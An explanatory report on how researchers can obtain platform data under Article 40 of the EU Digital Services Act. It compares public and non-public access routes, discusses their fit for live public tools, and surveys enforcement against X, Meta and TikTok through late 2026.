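Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to obtain data from very large platforms and search engines. The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. The conditions in the table come from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

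| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The platform | The national regulator where the platform is based |
| Who qualifies | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profit groups, who disclose their funding and can protect the data | Researchers who meet the same conditions and belong to a research institution |
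| What they may get | Data that anyone can see on the platform, in real time where technically possible | Internal data, sometimes only inside a secure system |
| Permitted purpose | Research on systemic risks in the EU | The same, or research on the platform's measures against those risks |
| Publication | No specific duty | Researchers must publish their results free of charge |

Public data would suit a tool like Who-Makes-Trends, which needs posts and profiles, but it would not be enough for Split Screen, because a public post doesn't show which men and women received it. A platform's internal data could provide that information for far more people than a newsroom could recruit.

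The rules do not settle whether researchers may feed the data into a live public tool. The promise of real-time data and the Commission's acceptance of descriptive studies as research both support such use. But researchers must use public data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. Marsh and Seiling note that it is unclear how far this restriction applies to what researchers produce from the data.

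A dashboard showing whose posts trend before a European election would have a good case, since harm to elections is one of the systemic risks, while a page about a television show's fans would have a weaker one. The original Who-Makes-Trends would probably not have qualified, because it covered only US trends. Its method would also be hard to defend under the GDPR, which specially protects data about racial origin.

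Non-public data also poses a practical problem. If researchers have to work inside a secure system, the platform sends them no data. They could still publish their findings, and perhaps update them every few months, but a page that updated every hour would probably need special permission.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The right to public data had little effect at X before anyone enforced it. Marsh and Seiling, citing the Commission's decision, report that for five months after the duty took effect, X had no procedure for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. X told the Commission about only three employees who handled requests, all of them part-time.

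In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It decided that a platform may not charge eligible researchers for public data, turn them away because they have no institution or live outside the EU, or forbid them by contract to copy public pages automatically (scraping). Facebook had used this kind of contractual ban against AlgorithmWatch.

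X then promised free access, faster decisions and new terms on scraping. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X until January 2027 to carry it out, followed by an outside audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient. X's promises could also prove temporary, because it was still challenging the decision in court in late July. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, warns that a successful appeal could change the obligations researchers depend on.

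Researchers can also sue. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, public data for a study of Hungary's elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the court accepted that an organisation can count as a researcher and can sue where it is based, which spares it an expensive case in Ireland. But other German courts do not have to follow the ruling, and the order covered access only until 30 June. The non-profit had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to go to court. Suing works better for a study with a deadline than for a tool that needs data every day.

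Even researchers with access may receive a distorted sample. Bekavac and Palmieri used test accounts to record posts on Instagram and TikTok around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then requested the same posts through the platforms' research services. Meta's follower thresholds alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts. Within weeks, 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. New posts could also take up to four days to appear in the research services, which is too slow for a tool that explains current trends.

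Such omissions can create a false gap. Suppose women write 50% of the posts from small accounts and 40% of those from large ones, and each group supplies half the posts users see. Women then write 45% of the posts users see, but a tool that receives only the large accounts' posts would report 40%. Bekavac and Palmieri could detect the omissions only because they had collected the posts independently. A tool that uses official data therefore still needs a small panel or some test accounts to check that data.

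In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. On 30 November 2026, it made some promises by Meta legally binding, but these concern how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the Commission's announcement, does not mention data for researchers.

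Access to non-public data has started slowly. Researchers have been able to apply since late October 2025, and regulators normally have 80 working days to decide. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one team that applied on 28 October and was refused the following February for failing five of seven conditions, although two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had obtained any data by then, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).
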